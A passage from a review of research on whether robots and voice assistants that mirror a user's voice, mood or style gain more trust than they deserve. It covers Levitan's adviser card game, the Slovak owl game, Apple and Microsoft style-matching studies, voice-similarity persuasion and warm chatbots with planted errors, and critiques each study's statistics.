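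It is therefore unknown whether Pepper's results would carry over to a mirroring robot. If people judge a robot's mistakes more harshly because they see it as a social partner, mirroring could also make their judgments harsher, since matching people's emotions made NAO seem to have more of a mind. Unlike Pepper, a mirroring robot would also respond to a user's annoyance at its mistake by sounding annoyed, when an apology might have helped.

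### Small groups, hidden operators and novelty

Small samples limit nearly all of this work. Even the Pepper experiment tested only men, with about 25 in each group. It could reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or more, which psychologists consider large. Studies this small can easily miss a real effect, and they are likely to overstate any significant effect they find.

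Another problem is that hidden operators controlled Virgil in the pilot, EDDIE's small talk and everything Pepper said. A person who understands the conversation can time a nod or an "uh-huh" far better than those robots could have alone. An operator also knows which version of the robot they are running, just as the human helpers in mimicry experiments knew whom they were copying. Systems that ran without an operator often worked poorly. The Turin team discarded 8 of its 27 matched conversations, and one man in Virgil's nodding group moved his foot 70 times but never his head, so the robot had nothing to copy. A robot built on a current speech-to-speech model would not need the transcription and translation steps that failed in Turin.

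Most participants also had little experience with robots. Ten of Virgil's twelve participants had never seen the robot before, and 83% of the older adults in Taiwan had dealt with robots less than once in the previous six months. People may enjoy a new machine so much that they barely notice small differences in its manner, or they may watch it so closely that they notice things they would later ignore. Kühnlenz and colleagues expected that curiosity about robots in public places might eventually turn into rejection. The longest of these experiments lasted an afternoon, so they don't show whether people would be comforted or irritated by a household robot that matched their mood every evening for a year, or would stop noticing it.

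## Experiments with voice advisers of equal quality

In most of the experiments with avatars and robots, it was unclear how much trust the machine deserved. A card game devised by Rivka Levitan at Columbia University avoids this problem. Players choose between two spoken advisers whose advice is equally good by design, and one of them adjusts its voice to the player's. If players consistently prefer that one, the quality of its advice can't be the reason.

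### How the game works

Levitan (2014) described the game in her doctoral thesis, *Acoustic-Prosodic Entrainment in Human-Human and Human-Computer Dialogue*. In ordinary Go Fish, a player asks an opponent for cards of a rank she already holds. The opponent hands over all the cards of that rank. If there are none, the opponent tells her to "go fish" and she draws from the deck. In Levitan's version, the opponent is a computer. A player earns 10 points for each card she wins and 100 for completing a set of four, and loses 50 when she has to fish. On each turn she asks one of two on-screen advisers, aloud and by name, and must request the rank it recommends. Each player plays three games of 15 turns.

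In an example from the thesis, the player holds an ace, a king, a queen, a seven, two threes and a two, and the computer holds three aces, two kings and two threes. Asking for aces would earn her 130 points, threes 120 and kings 20, while she would lose 50 for any other request. Advice to ask for kings is therefore 110 points worse than the best available, even though it seems to have helped. The player can't discover the difference, because she never sees the computer's cards and the program deals the computer a new hand after every turn.

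Both advisers follow the same rule, and each has a running score. Advice that completes a set adds 5 to the adviser's score, other successful advice adds 1 to 3 depending on the number of cards won, and advice that sends the player fishing subtracts 15. The adviser recommends whichever rank would bring its score closest to zero. With the hands above, an adviser starting from zero would recommend kings, which score 2. If its score had reached 9, kings would take it to 11 and a bad recommendation would take it to −6, so it would give the bad one. Levitan made the penalty large because players in an early trial minded losing points far more than they enjoyed winning cards.

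In the largest study, Gálvez and colleagues paid players in Buenos Aires about $4.50 an hour, plus a bonus of up to the same amount based on their points. The researchers told players in writing that the advisers ran on different AI algorithms, that both made occasional mistakes, and that the goal was to find out which had the "smarter" algorithm. Players therefore had a reason to choose carefully, although neither adviser would earn them more on average.

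### What a preference between equals can show

This design makes calibration easier to measure because researchers need to know only that both advisers deserve the same amount of trust, not how much. They also record which adviser players ask, so they measure behaviour rather than opinions on a questionnaire. Gálvez and colleagues swapped the advisers' names, faces and basic pitch between players, so a more appealing face can't explain a preference for the matching voice.

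The two advisers' advice is equally good only over many turns. In a single game, one adviser may send the player fishing early while the other never does. The matching adviser is no more likely to be the unlucky one, so these differences don't bias the result, but they make a small effect of voice harder to detect.

A more serious limitation is that the advisers were equally good, so players lost no points by choosing the one with the matching voice. Their preference had no basis in the quality of the advice, but it did them no harm. To test for harm, researchers would have to make the matching adviser worse and see whether players stayed with it. Players also had to follow the advice they received, so the game can't show whether a matching voice makes people accept a recommendation they would otherwise reject.

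The instructions probably also magnified any influence of the voice, because they led players to look for a difference in quality that did not exist. People who can judge answers for themselves have less need for the voice as a cue. But the woman asking about her father's cold remedy, like the players, can't judge the answer.

### Pilots in English, Spanish and Slovak

Levitan and colleagues report three small pilots. In the English pilot, 19 people in New York chose between two male advisers, Bobby and Freddy. One matched the player's speed and loudness, and the other varied its own at random. Levitan had first tried a voice that never changed, but players complained that "one helper sounds flat and boring". Players asked the matching adviser for help more often (p < 0.001). They were also less likely to call its voice annoying and tended to like it better.

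This is the clearest result in favour of matching, but the comparison with a randomly varying voice makes it hard to interpret. In Levitan's checks on the recorded sessions, the matching voice's loudness differed from the player's by 1.7 decibels on average, and the random voice's by 6.1. Players might have preferred a voice close to their own, or they might have disliked one that varied at random. A voice that followed another player's speech would have separated these explanations better.

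In the Spanish and Slovak pilots, the advisers had female voices, and only their speaking speed could change. The matching voice copied relative changes in the player's speed. Some players chose between it and a reversing voice, which slowed down when they sped up, and others chose between it and a static voice.

| Pilot | Players | Alternative to the matching voice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 19 | Random changes | Players asked the matching voice more (p < 0.001) |
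| Spanish | 14 | Reversing | Players asked the matching voice slightly less (p < 0.1) |
| Spanish | 12 | Static | No significant difference |
| Slovak | 10 | Reversing | Players asked the matching voice less (p < 0.05) |
| Slovak | 10 | Static | No significant difference |

Levitan and colleagues point out that the English pilot differed from the others in the features it matched, the comparison voice and the sex of the advisers. Any of these differences, or chance in groups this small, could explain why the result changed direction.

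### Slovak players and two owls

Beňuš, Trnka and colleagues (2018) used an adventure game to study the choice of adviser in *Prosodic entrainment and trust in human-computer interaction*. Thirty-two Slovak speakers, 18 women and 14 men, played a young wizard who faced up to 37 decisions. Before each one, two owls gave conflicting advice. One owl's pitch, loudness and speed moved with the player's, and the other's moved the opposite way. The owls' advice was not equally good, unlike the advice in the card game. Players could earn a bonus for doing well, but the game never revealed whether a decision had been right, so they had no evidence about which owl was better.

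In early trials, players' voices varied so little that the two owls sounded almost the same, so the team exaggerated the adjustments. When a player spoke 2% faster than usual, one owl sped up by 7% and the other slowed down by 7%.

Players followed the reversing owl more often, mostly because of the women. The men showed no strong preference. The main test (p = 0.001) seems to count each player twice, once for each owl, although following one owl always meant not following the other. A test of the difference between the sexes that used one score per player gave a weaker result (p = 0.017). Players who were more open to new experiences also favoured the reversing owl (p = 0.023), but this could easily be chance, because the questionnaire measured five personality traits and only this one showed a link.

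The men tended to say that they liked the matching owl more and that it had a better voice and gave better advice, but they did not follow its advice significantly more often. Women who followed the reversing owl more also tended to find it more likeable and to prefer its advice, but the women as a group had no preference between the voices. In the final decision, where pulling the wrong lever might kill the wizard, 14 of the 24 players who got that far followed the matching owl, which is close to an even split.

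### Four rounds in Buenos Aires

Gálvez and colleagues ran the card game with 98 speakers of Argentine Spanish between December 2015 and November 2017. In each of four rounds, about half the players chose between a matching adviser and a static one, and the rest chose between a matching adviser and a reversing one. The team looked at each round's results before deciding what to test next.

| Round | What the adviser matched | Chosen over a static voice | Chosen over a reversing voice |
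|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Speed | 142 of 330 turns (43%) | 173 of 345 (50%) |
| 2 | Speed, pitch and loudness | 193 of 405 (48%) | 180 of 315 (57%) |
| 3 | Pitch and loudness | 214 of 420 (51%) | 204 of 390 (52%) |
| 4 | Pitch and loudness, with speed reversed | 186 of 405 (46%) | 156 of 330 (47%) |

In the fourth round, the adviser in the last column did the opposite on all three features, matching speed and reversing pitch and loudness.

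Only two of the eight results differ significantly from an even split, and they point in opposite directions. In the first round, players chose a static adviser more often than the speed-matching one (p < 0.01). In the second, players chose the adviser that matched all three features more often than one that reversed them (p of about 0.01). These tests treat every turn as independent evidence, but the 330 turns in the first result came from just ten people, and a person who likes an adviser will keep choosing it. When the team allowed for differences between players, the first-round result became borderline (p < 0.1).

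Over all four rounds, players chose the adapting adviser over the static one on 735 of 1,560 turns, or 47%. If matching generally made people trust an adviser more, this share should be well above half.

The fourth round came closest to testing a prediction. Earlier rounds had suggested that players disliked matched speed and might like matched pitch and loudness together, so the team built an adviser that matched pitch and loudness but not speed. Players chose it slightly less than half the time against each of the two alternatives.

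### The loudness result

An average near half could result from effects that cancel out. To look for these, Gálvez and colleagues compared how far the adviser's voice had shifted on each turn with whether the player asked the same adviser again on the next. The table gives their pooled estimates from the games with a static alternative, which cover 1,456 turns by 45 people. The p-values were calculated from the published estimates and standard errors. Each voice row shows the effect of increasing the adjustment by one standard deviation, a typical difference between turns.

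| What happened on the turn | Change in the chance of keeping the adviser | p |
|---|---|---|
| More matching of loudness | +3.5 points | 0.03 |
| More matching of pitch | −2.8 points | 0.09 |
| More matching of speed | −1.5 points | 0.3 |
| More reversing of speed | −0.8 points | 0.6 |
| Advice completed a set | +7.4 points | 0.03 |
| Advice sent the player fishing | −15.7 points | < 0.001 |

Matching loudness had about a fifth as much influence as a bad piece of advice, in the opposite direction. Gálvez and colleagues call such effects "far from negligible", which is fair if the effects are real. The reaction to bad advice was no better justified. An adviser that has just given bad advice needs to give several good recommendations to bring its score back to zero, so leaving it at that point makes little sense, although players couldn't know this.

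The loudness effect is open to doubt. The pooled analysis included four estimates for the voice, so a result at p = 0.03 would not survive a standard correction for multiple tests. The pitch result misses the usual threshold even without a correction. The separate rounds produced 27 more estimates of this kind, and five of them met the team's loosest threshold, p < 0.1. Chance alone would produce two or three. This hints at some real effect but gives little guidance on which of the five to believe.

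The adjustment is also puzzlingly small. One standard deviation of loudness matching comes to about 1.4%, or less than one decibel for a voice at 60 decibels. Many listeners would barely notice that difference.

Gálvez and colleagues randomly assigned players to advisers, but they did not control how much the advisers' voices changed, which depended on the players. Players who spoke unusually loudly or softly heard a bigger adjustment from the matching adviser, and whatever had altered their voices, such as excitement about a good hand, might also have affected whether they stayed. The comparison between advisers doesn't have this weakness, and it shows no consistent preference for matching.

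### The games left out

Gálvez and colleagues excluded 98 of the 294 games. In five of these, players switched advisers 12 or more times. In the other 93, they switched fewer than three times, which the team took as a sign that they were not exploring the options as instructed. That concern is reasonable for the first game, but by the second or third, a player who never switched may have decided whom to trust, which is what the experiment was meant to detect. Players never switched in 4 of the first games, 19 of the second and 26 of the third.

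The team found similar results with looser limits, but those still excluded all 49 games in which the player never switched advisers. The team doesn't say which adviser these players stayed with. The published figures would understate the appeal of the matching voice if most stayed with it, and overstate it if most stayed with the other voice.

The first round shows how much such decisions can matter. Its players were probably the same people as in the Spanish pilot, since both studies had groups of 14 and 12 people who lived in Buenos Aires and heard advisers that adjusted only their speed. The pilot report found that players slightly disliked matching when the alternative was a reversing voice, but not when it was a static one. Gálvez and colleagues left out 33 of the round's 78 games and found the reverse.

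The players were also mostly young, and about two thirds were men. If Beňuš and colleagues are right that women respond to matching differently from men, a mostly male sample could miss that difference. The analysis allowed for an overall difference between men and women in how likely they were to keep an adviser, but not for a difference in how they reacted to its voice.

### Little emotion to match

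Players in Buenos Aires asked for advice in set phrases such as "Amanda, which card should I ask for?", and Amanda also answered in set phrases. The voices came from an older kind of speech synthesis. The game tests the mirroring of prosody but hardly tests the mirroring of emotion, because someone reading a stock question about cards shows little emotion to mirror. A frightened caller's voice might change far more, and a matching reply might mean more to them.

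Gauder, Reartes and colleagues (2018) suggest another problem in *Testing the effects of acoustic/prosodic entrainment on user behavior*. Players only asked for advice and advisers only gave it, and people speak differently when asking and answering. A reply that copies the sound of a request could therefore seem odd, which might explain why reversing voices sometimes did better. This explanation is weaker for the Buenos Aires experiment, where the system compared each request with the player's own earlier requests, which removed any constant difference between asking and answering.

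### Related games and an attempted replication

The US Air Force funded much of this work, and the project's final report, *Relationship between trust and entrainment in speech* (Benus, 2018), describes two further games. In one, players met two computer opponents in a guessing game and then chose which to face for a cash bonus, so they had a reason to pick the one they thought less skilled. Benus counts the result as favouring the voice that moved away from the player's. In the other, people judged whether spoken statements were true. *Prosodic facilitation and interference while judging on the veracity of synthesized statements* (2017) reports that the voice's prosody affected how quickly they answered, though a faster answer doesn't mean they believed more false statements. The effect was clearer when the analysis measured the voice's prosody relative to the listener's own.

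Benus, citing a paper then in preparation, also reports that matching all three features raised trust in the card game among both Slovak and Argentine players. A pilot that replaced the on-screen advisers with two NAO robots found no significant effect overall.

Ciaglo (2023) attempted a replication in a master's thesis at the University of Washington, *Developing a Framework for Metrics and Evaluation*. He built open-source software that lets researchers choose which features a voice should match and collect ratings online. In a trial run, people recorded a few sentences about the weather, heard a synthetic reply and rated how trustworthy it sounded from 1 to 7. They had nothing at stake and no advice to follow, so the trial tested first impressions rather than reliance.

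The analysis used 27 ratings from 11 people, three for each of nine combinations of pitch and volume. Ciaglo concluded that matching pitch lowered trust, as in the Buenos Aires experiment. Ciaglo also concluded that matching volume lowered trust, which contradicts Gálvez and colleagues. The average rating was 6.3 both when the voice matched pitch and volume and when it matched neither.

Even the agreement on pitch depends on which ratings Ciaglo kept. He discarded 50 of 77, mostly because of poor recordings. The three remaining ratings for a voice that matched only pitch average 3.7, against 6.3 for a voice that matched nothing. But the ten he discarded for the same pitch-matching voice also average 6.3. With every rating included, the pitch-matching voice averages 5.7 and the other 5.9, so the apparent penalty for matching pitch almost disappears. Including the discarded ratings isn't clearly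 right either, because some of those recordings may have produced poor matches, but three ratings are too few to confirm anything.

Nobody seems to have published a version of the adviser game that uses a speech-to-speech model. *An Experiment in Prosody and Trust in Human-Agent Interaction*, by Alvarado, Ward and Lameris, is a related study in which people played a collaborative game with an AI partner and rated its trustworthiness. It compared speech with and without prosody suited to the situation, though such prosody need not resemble the player's own. Google's optional affective dialog feature would make a modern version of the card game fairly easy to build, with the feature on for one adviser and off for the other. Researchers could hold the wording of the advice fixed, make the mood-matching adviser slightly worse than its rival, and count how many turns players take to leave it.

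## Studies that ask people how a matching voice seems to them

Levitan's card game recorded which adviser players chose. Most other studies of matching voices have people talk to a system and then answer questions about it. Their results look more favourable to matching, but the answers can reflect liking, politeness and novelty as well as trust.

### Apple's test of talkativeness

The study cited most often for the claim that mirroring builds trust is *Mirroring to Build Trust in Digital Assistants* (2019), by Metcalf and colleagues at Apple. It tested whether people trust an assistant more when it is as talkative as they are. A hidden experimenter operated the assistant, a method known as Wizard of Oz. The participants were 17 men and three women. In two of the three sessions, the assistant was either always chatty or always terse. When someone asked about their next meeting, the chatty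 version said that it looked like the meeting was after lunch at 2 p.m., and the terse version said "2 P.M."

In the last session, participants planned an evening out, with pictures as prompts so that they would choose their own words. The experimenter scored each of seven requests from 1 to 5 for chattiness, and the assistant gave the prepared answer with the same score. Answers about the weather ranged from "74 and clear" to one that began "Well, my sources are telling me" and added that there was probably no need for a jacket. The average trust rating rose from 4.0 before the study to 4.46 after it, on a seven-point scale where 4 was neutral. Metcalf and colleagues concluded that mirroring had increased trust.

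The study's design can't support that conclusion. The mirroring session always came last, and nobody had a final session without mirroring. Participants gave the first rating before they had used the study's assistant, so it presumably describes assistants they already knew. They then spent up to 56 minutes with an assistant that relied on a person to understand them and gave answers the team had written in advance. Participants might well have trusted such an assistant more even without mirroring, and with good reason.

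The trust score is also doubtful. According to the paper, participants rated statements about whether they liked interacting with the assistant, so the score may largely measure liking. The paper also reports a test statistic of 7.12, but its published averages and spreads for 20 people give about 13. The rise is significant with either figure.

Even a sound version of this experiment would reveal little about mood, because the assistant matched how much participants said rather than their tone. Its chattier answers also contained more information, such as the advice about the jacket. People didn't simply prefer an assistant like themselves either, since 70% preferred the chatty version but only 60% described themselves as chatty.

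### Microsoft's style-matching agents

*An End-to-End Conversational Style Matching Agent* (Hoegen, Aneja and colleagues, 2019) reports a Microsoft experiment in which 30 people talked to a voice agent for about 18 minutes on subjects such as films and a trip to London. For half of them, the agent followed changes in their pitch, loudness and speed, averaged over their last five utterances. It also had ten possible replies with much the same meaning, and chose the one closest to their own speech in length, repetition and use of pronouns. The other half served as a comparison group.

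The two groups did not differ reliably in their ratings of the agent's trustworthiness (p = 0.22) or of the interaction (p = 0.84). The team then divided participants by conversational style, using a distinction from the linguist Deborah Tannen. "High-consideration" speakers are slower and more hesitant, with longer pauses, while "high-involvement" speakers are faster and louder and often talk over the other person. The table gives the average trust ratings, with the last row calculated from the other two.

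| Participants | Matching agent | Other agent |
|---|---|---|
| High consideration | 4.56 (9 people) | 3.60 (5 people) |
| High involvement | 4.30 (6 people) | 4.36 (10 people) |
| Everyone | 4.46 (15 people) | 4.11 (15 people) |

High-consideration speakers trusted the matching agent more (p = 0.027), a result the paper's abstract highlights. The team had predicted that these speakers would respond more, which makes the result more credible. But the comparison includes only five people who met the other agent, and a direct test found no significant difference in how the two kinds of speaker reacted (p = 0.079).

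If the effect is real, better answers don't explain the extra trust, because matching changed how the agent spoke but not the information it could give. That information was limited. In one published exchange, a user planning the London trip asks where to go for afternoon tea, and the agent interrupts with "Yes, it does" and then says it doesn't know of anywhere.

*Designing Style Matching Conversational Agents* (Aneja, McDuff and colleagues, 2019) describes a separate experiment in which 30 people talked to a second Microsoft agent, an on-screen character with a face. In the matching version, the character copied the user's expressions while listening and adapted its way of speaking. People rated its non-verbal behaviour as more convincing than that of a character that matched nothing (4.33 against 2.21 on a seven-point scale). However, the questionnaire asked how far the character reflected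 the participant's emotions, so high scores may partly just confirm that the copying worked. Two people disliked having their expressions copied and felt uncomfortable. The paper gives no trust ratings for this character. It reports that matching made no significant difference to how likeable or intelligent people found the voice-only agent.

A later Microsoft paper, *Expressions of Style in Information-Seeking Conversation with an Embodied Agent* (Thomas, McDuff and colleagues, 2020), reports evidence that conversations run more smoothly when an agent detects and matches a person's style. Smooth conversation is part of rapport, but people could enjoy it without trusting the agent's answers enough to act on them.

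Hoegen et al. and Aneja et al. both warn that when a user is frustrated with an agent's answers, an agent that copies the frustration could make things worse. Hoegen et al. also cite research by Scissors et al. on text chat between people. Pairs who trusted each other repeated more of each other's words, especially positive ones, but similarity in negative words went with less trust. The trust may have caused the repetition, not the reverse. Even so, the finding gives designers little reason to think that echoing a worried user's language will win trust.

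### A car voice that suits the driver's mood

These experiments left participants in whatever mood they arrived in. In *Matching In-Car Voice with Driver State*, Jonsson, Nass and colleagues (2005) first made 40 drivers happy or upset by showing them five minutes of film clips. The drivers then used a simulator based on a video game while a recorded "Virtual Passenger" named Chris made 36 remarks, such as asking whether they found the lanes too narrow, in an energetic or subdued voice. Happy drivers with the energetic voice and upset drivers with the subdued one had less than half as many accidents, on average, as drivers with the opposite pairings. They also talked to Chris more and felt more alert.

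The paper calls the consequences of matching "enormous", but the difference in accidents is right at the usual threshold for statistical significance (p of about 0.05). *Improving automotive safety by pairing driver emotion and car voice emotion* (2005) appears to describe the same 40 drivers, so the two papers shouldn't count as separate evidence. No driver had a neutral voice or a silent car, so it is unclear whether a matching voice helped or a cheerful voice distracted drivers who were upset.

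The team chose Chris's voice before the drive and it never responded to how the driver sounded, so Chris did not mirror anyone. The subdued voice may not have matched upset drivers well either. The questionnaire that measured how upset they were included words such as "scared", "afraid" and "shocked", and scared people often speak fast and high, like the woman who asked about her father's cold remedy. The subdued voice may have worked for upset drivers because it was calm.

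Jonsson and colleagues did not measure trust, and Chris gave no advice that a driver could follow or ignore. The result still matters to designers because a voice that suits the driver's mood might make driving safer without making drivers more confident in the car's directions. The team warns that a voice would be exhausting if it changed with every passing emotion, and recommends that it also respond to longer-lasting moods.

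### Sounding like the listener or someone they know

A voice that mirrors the user's mood changes when that mood does, unlike a voice that resembles the user's own, which sounds like them whatever their mood.

The University of Cincinnati's *UC research: How AI voice cloning, similar voices increase persuasion* (2026) describes studies of vocal resemblance by Kimberly Hyun and her team. They measured timbre, the quality that distinguishes two voices even at the same pitch and volume. In more than 7,000 pitches from *Shark Tank*, a television programme where entrepreneurs ask investors for money, speakers were more persuasive when they sounded like the investor. In over 2,000 crowdfunding campaigns, speakers did better if their voices were close to the average for their audience. In four experiments with advertisements, people also trusted speakers more when they sounded similar or familiar.

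The television and crowdfunding records can't isolate the effect of the voice, because people who sound alike may also share an accent, an age or a background. The experiments are better evidence that resemblance itself persuades. But they used advertisements, and because the accuracy of the advertisers' claims isn't known, the experiments can't show whether listeners trusted them too much. According to the science magazine Nautilus, a company could in theory use recordings of a customer's voice commands to make advertisements that sound like that customer.

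Familiarity can affect how knowledgeable people think a machine is. Purdue Polytechnic's *Polytechnic researchers find 'familiar' AI-powered virtual agents trusted more* describes a virtual reality experiment with two agents that had the same knowledge of game development. One looked and sounded like a game development professor the participants knew, and the other had a generic appearance. Participants rated the familiar agent as more knowledgeable, trustworthy and likable.

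This is a clearer effect on perceived ability than either Apple or Microsoft found, but it probably has little to do with mirroring. The professor teaches game development, so participants had good reason to think he knew the subject, and they may have extended that opinion to his double. Matching a user's mood does not give a machine that kind of reputation. An agent that looked like a classmate would have tested familiarity without an expert's reputation.

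A much larger experiment suggests caution about how far a voice can change people's minds. Dolan (2026), in *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more politically persuasive*, describes the study, which was led by Ethan Busby of Brigham Young University and published in *PNAS*. The team recruited about 4,300 US adults in May and June 2025, and AI callers spoke to them live by phone about government spending on either defence or aid to the poor. The callers all had the same instructions, but some sounded male and others female. The caller's apparent sex made no meaningful difference to how persuasive it was.

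The effect of the voice varied around that average, depending on what the caller was saying. *The Sound of Persuasion*, a summary by the researchers' laboratory, reports that female-sounding callers were less persuasive when they argued for positions that conflicted with gender stereotypes.

The phone experiment does not contradict Hyun's results, because it mainly compared male and female voices, not similar and dissimilar ones. But it shows that a difference anyone can hear may have no overall effect on opinions, even in a study with thousands of participants. A mirroring voice usually changes much less than the difference between a male and a female voice. Because the experiment measured changes in political opinion, it can't show whether the callers seemed equally trustworthy or whether people would have accepted a false statement from them.

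### How much prosody contributes to trust ratings

Mirroring is one way to choose a voice's prosody, so its benefit depends partly on how much prosody matters at all. In the El Paso game, Alvarado and colleagues gave the AI player four versions of its speech, with or without suitable prosody and with or without recognisable words. Players judged that prosody contributed about 25% of the value of speech, though individual preferences varied, and they found it most useful for warnings, instructions and encouragement. The 25% covers the overall value of the speech, not just trust. Mirroring the player would have less to add, because it would have to improve on a voice that already suited the situation.

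Prosody can have a large effect on ratings when listeners have nothing else to judge by. In *Evaluating trustworthiness across ethnically diverse human and commercial synthesised voices*, Maltezou-Papastylianou, Scherer and Paulmann played 180 people in the UK recordings of six human and six synthetic voices. The voices spoke short, neutral sentences such as "Hi, the shops are still open," and listeners had no information about whether these were true. After each recording, they rated on a seven-point scale how far they agreed that the speaker sounded trustworthy. The synthetic voices scored higher than the human speakers did when speaking naturally. When the human speakers tried to sound trustworthy, their ratings rose by about one point, to roughly the same level as the synthetic voices.

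Listeners gave better ratings to faster and higher-pitched speech. Researchers who compare a mirroring voice with a static one could therefore mistake this general preference for an effect of mirroring. An assistant that copied a frightened user would move towards the kind of voice that these listeners rated as trustworthy, while one that copied a tired user would move away from it.

The preference is uncertain because it comes from only 12 speakers, and the analysis did not control for other features of their voices that might have affected the ratings. It may also depend on the setting. *Persistence of voice pitch bias against policy differences* (Cinar and Kibris, 2023) reports an online experiment in which voters choosing between otherwise identical candidates preferred the one with the lower voice. Maltezou-Papastylianou and colleagues cite research in which people favoured slower, lower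 voices in healthcare because they sound calming. A question about cold remedies and blood-pressure tablets is a healthcare question, so a tense voice could make an assistant seem less trustworthy when answering it.

The same study found no sign that listeners favoured speakers of their own ethnic group. White, Black and South Asian listeners all rated White human speakers highest. The study recorded only one man and one woman from each group, so the ratings could reflect differences between individual voices or prejudice, neither of which indicates whether a speaker is reliable.

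*The Manipulative Power of Voice Characteristics* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) went beyond ratings and tested whether changing only how a voice sounded could make people accept false information. The 36 participants did a question-answering task with synthetic female voices speaking Mandarin. When the voice had an authoritative tone, they selected the target answer 77.3% of the time, up from 22.7%. This is some of the most direct evidence that prosody can cause overreliance.

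However, the effective tone was authoritative and did not depend on how the participant sounded. An assistant that copied a frightened user's shaking voice would probably sound less authoritative, so mirroring might reduce this kind of influence. The risk would be greater with users who sound confident. If someone confidently asks a question based on a mistaken belief, a mirroring assistant could answer in an equally confident voice.

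### What ratings can show about calibration

Calculating the calibration gap requires trust and reliability to be measured on the same scale. A trust rating of 4.46 out of 7 can't be compared directly with a reliability of 80%, because there is no agreed rating that an assistant deserves for being right 80% of the time. Apple's half-point rise in trust could therefore mean better or worse calibration.

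Ratings of two systems are more informative when researchers know that the systems are equally good. Participants at Purdue who thought the agent resembling the professor was more knowledgeable than the unfamiliar agent were wrong, because both had the same knowledge. But the ratings don't show whether people overrated the familiar agent or underrated the unfamiliar one.

Neither Apple nor Microsoft varied the assistant's accuracy, so their ratings can't be used to tell whether mirroring reduces what Lee and See call resolution, which is how much people's trust differs between more and less capable assistants. For example, suppose people rated a good assistant two points above a poor one when both had plain voices, but only half a point above it when both mirrored the user. Mirroring would have reduced resolution, regardless of how it affected the average rating.

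Ratings would be easier to interpret if researchers asked people how many of an assistant's next ten answers will be right, instead of how trustworthy it seems. If the assistant usually gets about eight right, a rise in the average guess from six to eight is an improvement, and a rise from eight to nine and a half is overtrust. Researchers would still need to watch what people do with the answers, since opinions and behaviour can differ, as they did among the men in the Slovak owl game.

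Mirroring could also change what people do without changing their trust ratings. The University of Kansas' *Humanlike design of AI voice assistants helps users disregard security risks* reports that people enjoy voice assistants more when they sound human, and that this enjoyment makes the security risks seem smaller. If mirroring makes an assistant more pleasant to use, people might check its answers less often without thinking it is more accurate.

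## Experiments in which the AI is sometimes wrong

An experiment can reveal overreliance only if some of the system's answers are wrong. When an assistant is always right, anything that makes people accept more of its answers looks like an improvement. The studies closest to a proper test mostly vary the warmth of written text, not whether a voice mirrors the user's mood. A system can be warm whatever mood the user is in, so these results apply to mirroring only if mirroring also works by making a system seem friendly.

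Warmth could worsen calibration by making people accept more wrong answers or by making the system produce more of them.

### A cheerful chatbot with planted errors

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot to help. The chatbot's answer to each question was already on the screen, and three of the six answers were wrong. For example, it named the Anopheles mosquito as the single man-eating animal that has killed the most people, but the right answer was the Champawat tigress. Participants could question the chatbot further, search the web or ask another AI, while a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

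Some participants saw neutral answers and others saw the same answers rewritten in a warm style. The warm versions opened with "Amazing question!", included emojis and ended with a friendly offer to explore the topic further. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the warm chatbot 5.66 for warmth and the neutral one 4.78.

When the chatbot was wrong, the odds that participants agreed with it were about twice as high if it was warm (p = 0.030), though the true ratio could plausibly be from 1.1 to 3.9. Warmth had no detectable effect on whether participants checked the answers or on how many questions they got right overall.

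Warmth raised the odds of agreement almost as much when the chatbot was right (1.9 times, p = 0.057) as when it was wrong, which is the case the team stresses. The two estimates are too close to give good reason to think warmth worked differently on wrong answers. It seems more likely that people became more willing to agree with everything the chatbot told them, which in signal detection terms is a lower threshold rather than a loss of sensitivity.

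The paper does not give the percentage of answers each group accepted, but its estimates allow a rough calculation for a typical participant and question.

| Chatbot | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | All answers accepted | Calibration gap | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 73% | 34% | 54% | +0.04 | 0.39 |
| Warm | 84% | 51% | 68% | +0.18 | 0.33 |

On these figures, people's average reliance on the neutral chatbot was almost exactly right, and warmth made them accept too many answers. This result depends on the chatbot being right only half the time. If it had been right 95% of the time and people had accepted the same shares of right and wrong answers, the gap would have been −0.24 with the neutral chatbot and −0.12 with the warm one, so warmth would have brought people closer to the right level of reliance.

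More agreement with wrong answers did not clearly lower participants' scores on those questions. Each question had four options, so a person who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still choose another wrong one.

When the team asked participants how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, only seven mentioned its warmth. Four gave it as a reason to distrust the chatbot and three as a reason to trust it. The team concludes that warmth influenced people without their noticing. That is plausible, but people also leave things they noticed out of a short written answer.

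Whether people checked depended mostly on the person. Of the participants, 82 visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 never did. Participants who trusted chatbots more in general were less likely to look elsewhere and more likely to ask the same chatbot again. Liu and colleagues saw something similar when they planted falsehoods in a chatbot's replies. Some people who relied on the chatbot too much hesitated over a falsehood, but accepted it after asking the chatbot about it. With a voice assistant, asking again is the easiest way to check.

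The main result needs replication because it is one of eight tests of warmth in the paper and would not be statistically significant after a strict correction for that many tests. The team also excluded people who agreed with the chatbot every time and finished in under five minutes. Some of them were probably not paying attention, but others may have been the people who rely on chatbots most.

### An assistant that argued against experts

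In a larger experiment, the same team found no such effect of warmth on decisions. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) asked 407 people in the UK to imagine a city planning a flood barrier. In this scenario, experts recommended setting aside money for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants approved or rejected this budget, chatted with an assistant that argued the experts had exaggerated the risks, and then decided again.

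The assistant ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and used the same arguments with everyone. Some versions added praise and emojis, and some explained the arguments in terms of the participant's job, studies or hobbies. Of the people who had first approved the budget, 54% to 60% rejected it after the conversation, depending on the version. Neither the praise and emojis (p = 0.61) nor the personal explanations detectably changed the rejection rate.

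Participants who rated the assistant as more competent were more likely to follow it (p = 0.040), while emotional trust had no clear link with their decisions. If perceived competence drives reliance, a mirroring voice would increase reliance mainly by seeming knowledgeable, as the NAO robot did when it matched students' emotions. But participants gave these ratings after deciding, so following the assistant's advice may have led them to rate it as more competent.

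Warmth alone made the assistant less persuasive. The warm assistant lowered participants' confidence in the experts by about 7 points less, on a 100-point scale, than the plain one did (p = 0.031). An assistant that was both warm and personal was about as persuasive as the plain one. The team suggests that participants may have seen praise and personal references as attempts to persuade them. Warm answers were also easier to read, and the effect of warmth alone was no longer significant after the team adjusted for readability and length.

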